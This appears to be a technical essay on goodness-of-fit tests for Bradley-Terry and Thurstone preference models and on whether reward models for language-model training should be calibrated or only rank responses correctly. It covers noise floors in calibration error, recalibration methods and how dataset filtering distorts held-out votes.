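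For three closely matched objects, Mosteller's statistic depends only on the average of this count, so its expected value falls from 1 to 1/3. A test designed to reject a true model 5% of the time would then reject it less than 0.1% of the time. The chance of detecting the violation in Mosteller's example with 48 votes would fall from 16% to about 5%. Bock showed that the effect of the correlation can be bounded, which allows a valid test in some cases.

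Cattelan's review includes data of this kind from a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six universities in pairs as places to spend a semester abroad. I applied Mosteller's formula to the published counts and Thurstone scores, counting each "no preference" as half a vote for each side. The resulting chi-square statistic is about 5.5 with 10 degrees of freedom. The fit looks excellent, since the 5% threshold is 18.3 and independent votes would give 10 on average. But the votes are not independent, because every student judged every pair, apart from some missed comparisons. If the students had consistent rankings and the universities were equally popular, the average would be only 3.3, and 5.5 would be unremarkable.

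Mosteller noticed that baseball records tend to fit too well, and reported a suggestion that mixing home and away games might be the reason. If a team has a 25% chance of winning each game in one setting and a 75% chance in the other, and plays half its games in each, the variance of its win total is a quarter lower than that of a team with a 50% chance in every game. Vote counts for a pair of responses would be too regular in the same way if a developer recruited fixed numbers of annotators from two groups with opposite tastes.

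### A fit index without a benchmark

A measure of fit is of little use without an estimate of how well the model would fit by chance. The R package psych reports an index for Case V that compares the squared residuals with the squared observed shares, where 1 is a perfect fit. An example in its documentation, Personality Project's *Thurstone Case V scaling*, generates 100 random rankings of five objects, converts them to pairwise choices and fits the model. The fit is almost perfect, although the data are meaningless, and the documentation concludes that users need a better test.

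The index is high because every true share is one half, which equal scores reproduce. The typical residual is about 0.02, so the squared residuals are about 0.2% of the squared shares. These data would also pass Mosteller's test, as they should, because equal scores correctly describe random choices.

The index is more misleading when the model is wrong. For the first kind of prompt in the opening table, the squared residuals are about 1% of the squared shares, so the index is 0.99 however many people voted. With 100 votes per pair, Mosteller's test rejects the model on the same data.

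### Modern tests and the comparison graph

Mosteller's test assesses a single dataset but doesn't establish in general how small a violation can be detected. Makur and Singh (2024) derive a general result for the Bradley-Terry model, also called the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*. They measure the distance between the true vote shares and the closest shares that any scores could produce under the model. When people have compared every pair, this distance is roughly the root-mean-square error, so if the closest Bradley-Terry model is off by 0.05 on every pair, the distance is about 0.05.

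Makur and Singh then ask how large the distance must be for some test to keep the sum of the worst-case probabilities of a false alarm and a missed violation below one half. With k items, n votes per pair and every pair compared, this smallest detectable distance is proportional to 1/√(nk), so it halves with four times as many votes per pair or four times as many items. The result gives only this scaling. In practice, they set the cutoff by simulating data from many random Bradley-Terry models and taking the value that 95% of the simulations stay below.

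Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, extend the approach to a family of curves that includes Case V. They fit the scores on half of the votes and use the other half to estimate the squared distance. They estimate the square of the true share as Z(Z−1)/(n(n−1)), where Z of the pair's n votes in the second half favour the first item. This is correct on average, whereas squaring the observed share would give too high an estimate because chance variation adds to it. The formula needs at least two votes, so the test ignores pairs with fewer.

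The power of these tests depends on the comparison graph, whose points are the items and whose lines are the pairs that people compared. A constraint arises only where lines form a closed loop. For a connected graph, the number of constraints is the number of compared pairs minus k−1. With four responses this gives:

| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C, C–D (a chain) | 3 | 0 |
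| A–B, A–C, A–D (one response against the rest) | 3 | 0 |
| A–B, B–C, C–D, D–A (a ring) | 4 | 1 |
| All pairs | 6 | 3 |

Any vote shares strictly between 0 and 1 fit the first two designs exactly, however many people vote. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (2020) considers a more general setting, in which people choose from sets of any size. It examines tests of the assumption that the relative odds of two options don't depend on what else is on offer, and shows that the average length of the loops and how they are dispersed determine how hard a violation is to detect.

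Makur and Singh's 2025 test gives a weaker guarantee per compared pair when the design is sparse. The test reaches the same 1/√(nk) scaling on every comparison graph, but their distance divides by the number of items, not the number of compared pairs. On a single ring of k items, the guarantee therefore corresponds to an average error per compared pair of about 1/√n, up to a constant, and a longer ring brings no guaranteed improvement. We don't know whether a better test could do more with a ring, because the proven lower limit is smaller than what their test achieves. No test can assess pairs that nobody compared, since any preference share on those pairs is consistent with the data.

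The 2024 test gave varying results on real data. It rejected the Bradley-Terry model for most of the time spans examined in one-day international cricket matches between eight teams from 1999 to 2017. Makur and Singh attribute this partly to home advantage, which a single score per team cannot represent. For 15 American football teams from 2001 to 2016, the model fitted much better over short spans than over long ones, probably because team strength changes over the years.

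The 2025 test used votes from Chatbot Arena, where the items being compared are whole language models. Makur and Singh split the votes at random many times and ran the test on each split. The test statistic exceeded the 95% cutoff in about 10% of splits for small groups of the most frequently compared models, but in about 60% of splits for 21 models. Some of this increase may come from the test being more sensitive with more items, not from a worse fit. The result does not carry over directly to reward models, because a language model's leaderboard score summarises its performance across many prompts, while a reward model scores individual responses.

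### What the scores mean when the model is false

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model yields scores even when the model's assumptions are false. Makur and Singh prove that, under mild conditions and with enough votes, these scores approach the unique set that maximizes the expected likelihood under the true vote shares.

When people compare every pair equally often, these scores make each item's predicted total of wins equal its actual total. This follows from setting the slope of the likelihood to zero. In the opening table, A wins 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.50 comparisons on average on the first kind of prompt and 0.61 + 0.89 = 1.50 on the second, which is why both kinds get the same scores. The fit discards any information in the individual pairs beyond these totals. Fang and colleagues note that, among all sets of pairwise probabilities with given average win rates, the Bradley-Terry probabilities have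 the highest entropy, so they are the least certain.

The scores also depend on which pairs people compare. On the first kind of prompt, where every share is 0.75, comparing all three pairs gives a gap of 1.51 between A and C, which predicts a share of 0.82 for A over C. Comparing only A with B and B with C gives a gap of 2.20 and a predicted share of 0.90, while comparing only A with C gives a gap of 1.10 and a predicted share of 0.75. The annotators' preferences are the same in all three cases, so if the model were true, the gaps would be the same too.

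Different fitting methods can also give different scores. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines Bradley-Terry scores as the least-squares fit to the log-odds. This matches the usual definition when the model is true, but for three shares of 0.75 it puts A ahead of B by 0.73 instead of 0.76.

Misspecification can even change how items are ranked. Makur and Singh construct examples in which one item beats the others more often on average than a second item but gets a lower Bradley-Terry score. As the number of items k grows, the distance between these examples and the model shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. The smallest detectable distance shrinks at the same rate if the number of votes per pair is fixed. Their scores come from a random walk that moves between items according to the vote shares. A likelihood fit cannot produce this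 reversal when every pair is compared equally often, because it then ranks items by their total wins.

### One pair per prompt

Many preference datasets have only one pair of responses for each prompt, so the Bradley-Terry form places no constraint on them. If a fraction p of annotators prefer A to B, with p strictly between 0 and 1, a score gap of log(p / (1 − p)) reproduces that fraction exactly. Each prompt has its own gap, and no gap restricts any other. Some scoring function therefore fits every vote share perfectly, even if a third response to each prompt would have revealed a violation. The same is true of Thurstone's Case V, so these data cannot distinguish the two models.

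A held-out calibration check on such data tests the reward model's learned scoring function, not the Bradley-Terry form. If the model predicts 0.9 for pairs with a true share of 0.7, different scores would have given the correct prediction, so the fault lies in the training data, the network or the training procedure. Passing the check shows that the network learned suitable score differences for these pairs, but preferences among responses that nobody compared could still follow any pattern.

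A network's reward gaps, however, are not independent of one another. Suppose three prompts are nearly identical, and people compared A with B on the first, B with C on the second and A with C on the third. If the network treats the prompts alike, its gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two gaps, just as it would on a single prompt. A false Bradley-Terry assumption could then worsen its predictions. The calibration check would show the error but not whether the assumption caused it, since a poorly trained network could produce the same diagram.

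Testing the structure of the preference model requires several responses to the same prompt, compared in a closed loop (such as A with B, B with C and C with A), with repeated votes on each pair. A developer can run the test without a reward model by giving each response its own free score, fitting the scores to the votes and applying a goodness-of-fit test. If the fit fails the test, no reward model that assigns single scores under the Bradley-Terry formula can match the votes, however well it is trained.

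Held-out data can also serve this purpose if the developer holds out pairs instead of whole prompts. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of language models' preferences among films, uses this design alongside a count of circular preferences. It fits a strength for each film on four fifths of the compared pairs and predicts the rest, rotating through five splits. The prediction for a held-out pair is based on each film's comparisons with other films, so it relies on the distances between strengths adding up. On the first kind of prompt in the opening table, scores fitted to A–B and B–C would predict a share of 0.90 for A over C, but the share in the held-out votes would be about 0.75.

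## The case that only the ranking matters

A reward model that predicts a vote share of 0.90 for A over C, when the true share is 0.75, still ranks A above C, so the error doesn't matter to a developer who only wants the better response. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model needs to rank responses, not predict vote shares. They compare it to neural classifiers, which people use for their accuracy even though the classifiers are overconfident.

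### Order consistency

A learned reward function is order-consistent if, for any two responses, it gives the higher score to the one with the higher true reward. With r̂ for the learned reward and r for the true one, the condition is

(r̂(A) − r̂(B)) × (r(A) − r(B)) > 0.

This holds for every pair exactly when r̂ = h(r) for some strictly increasing function h. Applying h can change the spacing between rewards, and therefore the predicted probabilities, but it preserves the order of the responses.

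Nobody observes the true rewards, so a developer can only count how often the model's order agrees with annotators' votes. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators pick the better response more reliably when the gap in true reward is larger, as they do under both Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model. They prove that a reward model has nearly the right order if it agrees with nearly all the votes. The guarantee covers few real datasets, because it requires agreement with more than 85% of votes, which even a perfect ranking cannot reach when annotators often disagree.

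One alternative to Bradley-Terry splits each comparison into two training examples, labelling the chosen response a win and the rejected one a loss. An ordinary classifier is trained to predict the label from a single response, and its log-odds are used as the score. The classifier therefore estimates how often a response beats the others it was compared with. Suppose three responses have true scores of 2, 0 and −2, and people compare every pair equally often. The responses win 93%, 50% and 7% of their comparisons, so the classifier scores them 2.6, 0 and −2.6. The order is right, but the gaps are 30% too wide, so a calibration check would show overconfidence.

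The classifier can also get the order wrong if opponents are not chosen at random. Suppose the true scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and people compare only the top two with each other and the bottom two with each other. The second-best response wins 27% of its comparisons and the third-best wins 73%, so the classifier ranks the third-best above the second-best.

Sun and colleagues compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models, two datasets, six levels of label noise and four dataset sizes. An existing reward model supplied the labels in place of annotators, with error rates between 5% and 38%. Each newly trained reward model picked the best of 500 responses, and the existing model scored the pick. The classifiers generally made better picks. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but their picks worsened faster as errors increased.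 The simulated labels followed the Bradley-Terry formula, with true scores multiplied by a constant, so a model of exactly the right form can still choose worse responses than one whose probabilities are wrong.

### Picking the best of n responses

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Applying a strictly increasing function to every score doesn't change which response scores highest, so the developer keeps the same one. The function can differ between prompts, because the developer compares only responses to the same prompt.

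Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, give the resulting probability of a response y, assuming that no two responses have the same score:

n × (original probability of y) × C(y)^(n−1).

Here C(y) is the fraction of the language model's own responses that score below y. With n = 4, a response at the median becomes half as likely as before, and one at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely. The scores affect the result only through C(y), which depends only on rank. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-n. So the ranking view is correct for best-of-n. For the same reason, the 12,000 runs could not have shown a benefit from good calibration, since all of them ended in a best-of-500 choice.

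### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning is harder for the ranking view, because it uses the sizes of the scores. The usual objective is the average score minus λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new language model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. (Many papers write β for λ.) The objective can be rearranged into a constant minus λ times the KL divergence between the new model and the distribution

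π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/λ),

where π_ref is the original model. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the optimum.

Only the ratio r/λ appears in this formula, so changing λ can offset a uniform error in the scores. Developers often try several values of λ, as Balashankar and colleagues did, and keeping the best one removes the error even if no one detects it.

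Tuning λ cannot correct a scale error that varies. Suppose every true gap is 1, but the reward model's gaps are 1 on coding prompts and 2 on medical ones. With λ at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the better response by the intended 7.4 on coding prompts, but by 55 on medical prompts. Raising λ to 1 lowers the medical factor to 7.4, but also lowers the coding factor to 2.7. The same problem arises within a single prompt if the reward model stretches only the gaps between its highest-scoring responses.

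Defenders of the ranking view can reply that correct vote shares may be the wrong target. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, consider two responses that beat a reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their Bradley-Terry scores differ by 2.3, so training at λ = 1 multiplies the better response's probability relative to the other's by ten. If the reference is already good, a person would hardly notice the difference between the two. Wang and colleagues instead train on log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference's score. This keeps the order of the responses but cuts the factor from 10 to 1.01.

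This curved function needs a reference point because the zero of the scale is arbitrary for each prompt. Without one, the transformation would put scores of 2 and 1 0.19 apart, but scores of 7 and 6 only 0.002 apart. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference at an estimate of the 85th percentile of the original model's scores on the prompt. AI judges preferred the results of training on the transformed rewards to those of training on raw scores, at the same distance from the original model. The trained language model was a small version of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, and the experiment did not measure whether the raw scores were calibrated. But it does show that calibrating scores to votes does not determine which gaps between scores are best for training.

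### Training on ranks instead of scores

A developer can also remove the distances between scores from reinforcement learning. Balashankar and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each training prompt from the original model and replaced every score with the fraction of those responses that it beat. They call this calibration, but they don't mean agreement between predictions and votes. Any increasing transformation of the scores leaves these fractions unchanged. At the same KL divergence, training on the fractions gave better win rates than several established methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and similar ones on summarisation, as judged by a larger reward model.

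Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, removes some of the effects of score errors that leave the ranking unchanged. It samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. This cancels any error that shifts or stretches all the scores for a prompt, even if the stretch differs between prompts, so it would remove the mismatch between coding and medical prompts.

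GRPO does not cancel a distortion that changes some score gaps more than others. Scores of 0, 1 and 3 become −1.07, −0.27 and 1.34, so training discourages the middle response. Scores of 0, 2.5 and 3 have the same order but become −1.40, 0.51 and 0.89, so training encourages the middle response. *RRC* (2026), a paper on building rewards from comparisons, concludes from the same formula that GRPO needs well-calibrated score differences as well as the right order. *GRRM* (2026), on machine translation, stresses the order, because a swapped pair pushes training in the wrong direction.

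*GOPO* (2026) replaces the standardised scores with equally spaced ranks from 2 down to −2, so three responses always receive 2, 0 and −2. The paper claims this improves on GRPO for tasks without verifiable answers. According to a textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the method reaches GRPO's final quality in fewer steps, and its lead grows as the reward model becomes noisier or worse calibrated.

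The four uses differ in which errors they tolerate:

| Error in the scores | Best-of-n | KL penalty, tuned λ | GRPO | Ranks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every gap doubled | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Gaps doubled on some prompts only | Harmless | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless |
| Gaps distorted within a prompt, order intact | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful | Harmless |
| Order wrong | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |

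Using only the ranking discards information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose the best response to one prompt would beat the worst with 51% of the votes, and on another prompt with 95%. Ranks give both prompts an equally strong training signal, and so does GRPO's division by the standard deviation if the scores are evenly spaced. A calibrated reward model would have shown that the choice between responses to the first prompt hardly matters.

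### A perfect ranking that trains slowly

Razin and colleagues tested whether ranking responses correctly is enough for reinforcement learning. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and made a second reward model from it with exactly the same ranking but less separation between responses. They put all their reward models on a common scale, so shrinking every gap by the same factor would have had no effect. They then trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on each reward model.

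Training with the squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own response pairs correctly. It was slower because the squeezed model's scores varied little among the responses that the language model was likely to produce, and this low reward variance weakens the training signal. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles this lower bound.

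This refutes the claim that only the ranking matters, but it is not evidence for calibration. During the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the less accurate reward models did better than the true reward, whose distances were right by definition. An overconfident reward model could likewise train a policy faster than a calibrated one if its errors spread the rewards of likely responses further apart. Accuracy mattered more over longer runs, because training on an imperfect reward model eventually stopped improving the true reward and could reduce it.

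### What recalibration can repair

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues found effective for classifiers, divides every score gap by a constant T. The developer chooses T to minimise the log loss on held-out votes. With T = 2, a gap of 2 becomes 1 and the predicted probability drops from 0.88 to 0.73. This corrects a reward model that is overconfident by the same factor everywhere.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It maps predicted probabilities to observed frequencies with a step function that never decreases. Suppose four equally large bins with predictions of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 have observed frequencies of 0.55, 0.70, 0.66 and 0.80. Because the frequency drops from 0.70 to 0.66, the method merges the two middle bins and predicts their average, 0.68, for both. Isotonic regression can correct overconfidence that affects only some score ranges, but it needs more votes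 and creates ties.

Neither method can correct a wrong order. If 60% of annotators prefer B but the reward model scores A higher, temperature scaling divides the gap by a positive number, which leaves A ahead. Isotonic regression, fitted to every pair in both orders, can at most shrink A's lead to a tie.

Recalibration is also mathematically limited in reinforcement learning, which requires a score for each response and not just a probability for each pair. Gaps between scores add up, so a correction that turns a gap of 1 into 0.8 must turn a gap of 2 into 1.6. The only increasing functions that always preserve these sums multiply every gap by a constant, which is temperature scaling. Dividing the scores by a temperature T has the same effect as multiplying λ by T, so a developer who already tunes λ would end up with the same language model.

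Recalibration can help if it uses more than the score gap. A separate temperature for each topic would fix the mismatch between coding and medical prompts, which no single λ can do. Some evidence suggests that one correction does not suit all topics. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) fitted a two-parameter correction to an AI judge's probabilities that answers to maths problems were correct. The correction worsened the judge's ECE in all four other domains where they applied it, raising it from 0.199 to 0.300 on instruction following.

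### CHARM: correcting a bias towards one source

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, use human votes to correct the ranking itself. They found that reward models overrate responses from certain language models, especially preference-trained ones. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, which sometimes outscored models with much higher ratings on Chatbot Arena.

For each of 20,000 prompts, Zhu and colleagues collect one response from the overrated model and one from a reference model, GPT-4o-mini. If the overrated model's Arena rating is d points above the reference's, it should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of comparisons. They find the single offset that, when added to the overrated model's scores, makes its average predicted win probability equal this fraction. They then relabel the pairs using the adjusted scores and train the reward model on the new labels. If the offset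 is −1.5, a response from the overrated model that led by 1 now trails by 0.5, so the pair's label flips.

They applied this to five reward models and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs with subtle differences and varied styles. The reward model with the largest bias, from the Skywork series, improved from 69.9 to 71.5 on average and from 68.7 to 73.9 on chat. Training on the uncorrected labels left its average at 70.0, so the extra training alone does not explain the gain. Three others improved by 0.5 to 1.1 points, though for one the uncorrected labels worked just as well. The fifth, which started with little bias, got 0.3 points worse.

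The offset is imprecise because it penalises everything typical of the overrated model. Before the correction, emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in chosen responses as in rejected ones; afterwards, they appeared 0.6 times as often. The bias also varied by topic, from 0.32 for maths to 0.89 for factual questions on the paper's own measure. Separate offsets for six categories gave an RM-Bench average of 72.3, compared with 71.4 for a single offset.

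Zhu and colleagues also tested how the correction affected a language model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of chosen and rejected responses and needs no separate reinforcement learning stage. On the most lenient measure of IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 72.1 before training, 72.3 after training with the original Skywork model and 74.5 with the corrected one. On the strictest measure, it scored 56.8, 56.2 and 57.7. DPO used only which response scored higher, so the gain came from a better ranking. A calibration check split by source model could have revealed the bias, but correcting it helped because it changed the ranking.

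### Does better calibration improve the trained language model?

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to link reward model metrics to human preference after training, in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. For their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, they used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Its top-scoring response became the chosen one, and a response at a random rank became the rejected one. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models and some untrained ones.

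Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human preference pairs predicted the final Arena scores best. Measures of how well a reward model ranked whole language models, such as Spearman correlation, had almost no predictive value. Accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories predicted the scores better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a language model can exploit any weak spot in the reward model during training.

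The benchmark also includes a Brier score, whose published correlation with the final Arena score on hard prompts is about −0.06, compared with about 0.71 for accuracy. With nine reward models, the accuracy figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. This Brier score also concerns the ranking of whole language models, not individual votes. More importantly, the training pairs depended only on the order of the reward scores, so any increasing transformation of those scores would have produced the same nine language models. The experiment shows that order matters, but it could not have detected a benefit from calibration.

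Agnihotri and Kapoor came closer in November 2026. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on maths problems, using a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the rewards counted. One reward came from a 27-billion-parameter model trained to give probabilities, and the other from the same underlying model's next-token probabilities. They recalibrated both rewards in the same way before training. On the answers the language model produced during training, the first reward had an ECE of 0.074 and the second 0.141.

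The better-calibrated reward led to 76.8% accuracy on a test of 500 maths problems, against 75.5% for the other. The difference of 1.3 points has a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1, and each figure comes from a single training run. Even a clear difference could not have been attributed to calibration alone, because the better-calibrated reward also ranked answers better. When only one of eight answers was correct, it ranked that answer first 59% of the time, against 52% for the other. Both rewards also predicted whether an answer was correct rather than how people would vote.

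There is therefore very little evidence on whether better calibration improves a trained language model. Comparing existing reward models will not settle the question, because Thies and colleagues found that the better-calibrated ones also tend to be more accurate. A direct test, which none of these studies ran, would use two reward models that rank the responses to every prompt identically but differ in how well the gaps between their scores match human vote shares. Researchers would train a language model on each, tune λ separately and have people compare the results.

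## Whether the held-out votes can support the test

A developer has to know the human vote shares to tell which of two reward models matches them better, but a few votes per pair give only a rough estimate. Even a perfectly accurate model's predictions will differ from that estimate, and the difference can be larger than the errors the check is meant to detect.

### The noise floor

Take a pair with true vote share p, and let v be the observed share among n annotators drawn independently from the population. As in Mosteller's test, v then has variance p(1−p)/n. If the reward model predicts q, the expected squared distance between the prediction and the observed share is

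E[(q − v)²] = (q − p)² + p(1−p)/n.

The first term is the model's error. The second is a noise floor that remains even when q equals p. At p = 0.7 the floor is 0.21 with one vote, 0.0525 with four and 0.021 with ten. A model that is off by 0.1 on such a pair adds only 0.01.

Lemma 1 in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, which trains ensembles of reward functions to match vote shares, gives the same result for a whole dataset. The expected error measured on the data equals the true error plus a constant C, the average of p(1−p)/n over the pairs. C depends on the pairs and the number of votes but not on the model. Two models tested on the same votes can be compared fairly because C cancels in the difference. But one model's measured error does not show on its own whether the model is good. The human-annotated datasets in that paper average 3.5 votes per pair (HelpSteer2),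 4.0 (MultiPref) and 7.56 (Reddit TL;DR), so the floor for an evenly divided pair is about 0.07, 0.06 and 0.03, respectively.

Nobody knows p, but the votes themselves can be used to estimate the floor. The quantity v(1−v) averages p(1−p)(n−1)/n, which is slightly less than p(1−p) because votes lie closer to their own average than to the true share. Dividing it by n−1 instead of n makes up the difference:

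corrected error = (q − v)² − v(1−v)/(n−1).

The expected value of this expression is exactly (q − p)², but the estimate for a single pair can be negative. If three of four annotators prefer the first response and the model predicts 0.7, the corrected error is 0.0025 − 0.0625 = −0.06. Only the average over many pairs is informative.

The correction needs at least two votes per pair. With two votes, it simplifies to (q − first vote) × (q − second vote). Each factor averages q − p, and because the two annotators vote independently, the product averages (q − p)². With one vote, the formula becomes 0/0, and no other formula using a single vote averages (q − p)² for every p.

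For example, a model might predict 0.7 for every pair when half the pairs have a share of 0.9 and half have a share of 0.5. With one vote per pair, the higher-scoring response wins 70% of the time, exactly as it would if every share were 0.7. With two votes per pair, the annotators agree on 66% of pairs, compared with 58% if every share were 0.7. The corrected error averages 0.04 for the mixed shares and would average zero if every share were 0.7. With 500 pairs, its standard error is about 0.01, so a second vote on each pair is enough to detect this fault, even though ECE is zero.

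### Bias in the expected calibration error

ECE does not need repeated votes on the same pair, because it pools votes on many pairs in each bin. But it averages absolute distances, so it has its own noise floor: chance variation can only push a perfectly calibrated model's ECE above zero. With one vote per pair and predictions spread evenly over ten bins, such a model has an expected ECE of about 0.07 with 200 pairs, 0.03 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000.

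*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured this bias in simulated classifiers whose true calibration was known, and found it was worst for perfectly calibrated ones. With a 5% false alarm rate, a test needed more than 10,000 examples to detect a calibration error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 it could reliably detect only errors above 10%. These figures come from one family of simulated calibration curves, so they are a rough guide for reward models.

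Errors that cancel within a bin lower ECE. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) estimated an image classifier's calibration error at about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high. Using more bins reduces the cancellation but leaves fewer votes in each bin, which raises the noise. The best number of bins therefore grows with the size of the dataset.

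Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with bins that held equal numbers of examples than with bins of equal width. This matters for reward models whose predictions cluster around one half, as those of the smaller models in *RewardUQ* did. With equal-width bins, most pairs would fall in the middle and the outer bins would be nearly empty.

Kumar and colleagues study a correction, first used in meteorology, that has the same form as the one for single pairs. In each bin, it subtracts f(1−f)/(m−1) from the squared distance, where f is the observed frequency and m is the number of votes. With the correction, the number of votes needed for an accurate estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than in proportion to it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends the corrected version for hypothesis tests because the uncorrected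 one rejects well-calibrated models too often.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) estimate calibration error without bins in *V-ECE*. They fit a recalibration function on part of the data and use it to judge whether each remaining prediction q is too high or too low. If q is judged too high, its vote y (1 or 0) adds q − y to the estimate; if q is judged too low, the vote adds y − q. For a prediction of 0.8 with a true frequency of 0.7, the right judgment adds 0.1 on average and the wrong one adds −0.1. Wrong judgments can therefore only lower the expected estimate, which never exceeds the true calibration error. For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected estimate is zero. Berta and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate is impossible even in the simplest setting.

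### Intervals that resample whole prompts

Each of these estimates needs an interval, usually computed with the bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the data. Resampling single votes or pairs makes the interval too narrow because different votes and pairs can share prediction errors. Votes on the same pair share the same error, and if a reward model scores one response too high, the model's predictions are off for every pair that contains that response.

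Comparing four responses to each of 200 prompts in all six pairs gives 1,200 pairs. If the errors on any two pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2 times what it would be for unrelated pairs. The 1,200 pairs then carry as much information as 600 unrelated ones, and the correct interval is 41% wider than one calculated as if the pairs were unrelated.

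To allow for this, the developer draws 200 prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the pairs and votes for each prompt drawn, and recomputes the estimate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This works well for the corrected squared error, which is an average over pairs, but less well for plain ECE, because each resample adds more chance variation and pushes the values further upwards.

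### A simulated reference instead of zero

Another way to deal with the noise floor is to simulate it, as Bakshi, Wang and Shahid (2026) did in *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference*, a pilot study of AI judges that look at charts. Ten people each saw 24 pairs of charts and chose the first, the second or "equal preference". Five AI models judged each pair ten times, with some randomness in their answers.

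For each pair, the researchers used entropy to measure how evenly the people's choices and the model's choices were split. Entropy is 0 bits for a unanimous verdict and 1 bit for an even split between two options. They then took the median difference between the people's entropy and the model's over the 24 pairs. Even a model whose choice probabilities matched the true shares would not match the panel exactly, because ten votes and ten model runs are both small samples.

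Bakshi and colleagues therefore built a calibrated reference. For each pair, they started with a prior that treats all possible vote splits as equally likely, updated it with the ten human votes and drew a plausible true split from the result. They then drew ten simulated votes from that split and compared them with the real panel. Drawing the split at random, rather than copying the observed shares, allows for the uncertainty left by having only ten votes. If nine people choose one chart and one chooses the other, the favourite's share in these draws averages 10/13, or 77%, rather than the observed 90%.

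Over 2,000 repetitions, the median entropy difference was 0.02 bits, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.20. The reference was more certain than the panel on 11 of the 24 pairs on average, and on 15 at most. Four of the five AI models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.5, had median differences of 0.88 to 0.91 bits and were more certain than the panel on 21 to 24 pairs, far more than the small samples could explain. The fifth, Phi-4 Multimodal, came close to the reference at 0.19 bits, but its answers varied because it was unstable rather than because it had captured the panel's disagreement. It misidentified the chart type, or failed to name one, in 57% of its responses.

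The same idea is simpler to apply to a reward model, which outputs a probability directly. The developer treats the model's predictions as the true vote shares, simulates as many votes on each pair as the real data contain, and computes ECE on the simulated votes. Repeating this shows what ECE a perfectly calibrated model would get from a dataset of that size. For the invented five-bin table of 1,000 pairs with an ECE of 0.04, the simulated values would average about 0.024, so the ECE is only modest evidence of a fault. The two outer bins are much stronger evidence, since each is about three standard errors from the diagonal.

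### Filtering changes the target

These corrections assume that the held-out votes are a random sample of what annotators think. Public datasets often break this assumption because their creators remove disagreement before release. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that the original release of HelpSteer2, a widely used dataset from Nvidia, left out examples with high disagreement. With help from the dataset's creators, they restored the individual annotations and found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 24% of pairs. In MultiPref, another dataset, the figure was 39%.

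*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team filtered a later set of direct comparisons on the same prompts. Three to five annotators marked each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The team kept the three most similar marks for each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which those marks were more than two points apart, because they could not estimate the preference confidently. They then dropped the 22% on which the average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa (0 at chance level, 1 when perfect), rose from 0.489 in the raw data to 0.878.

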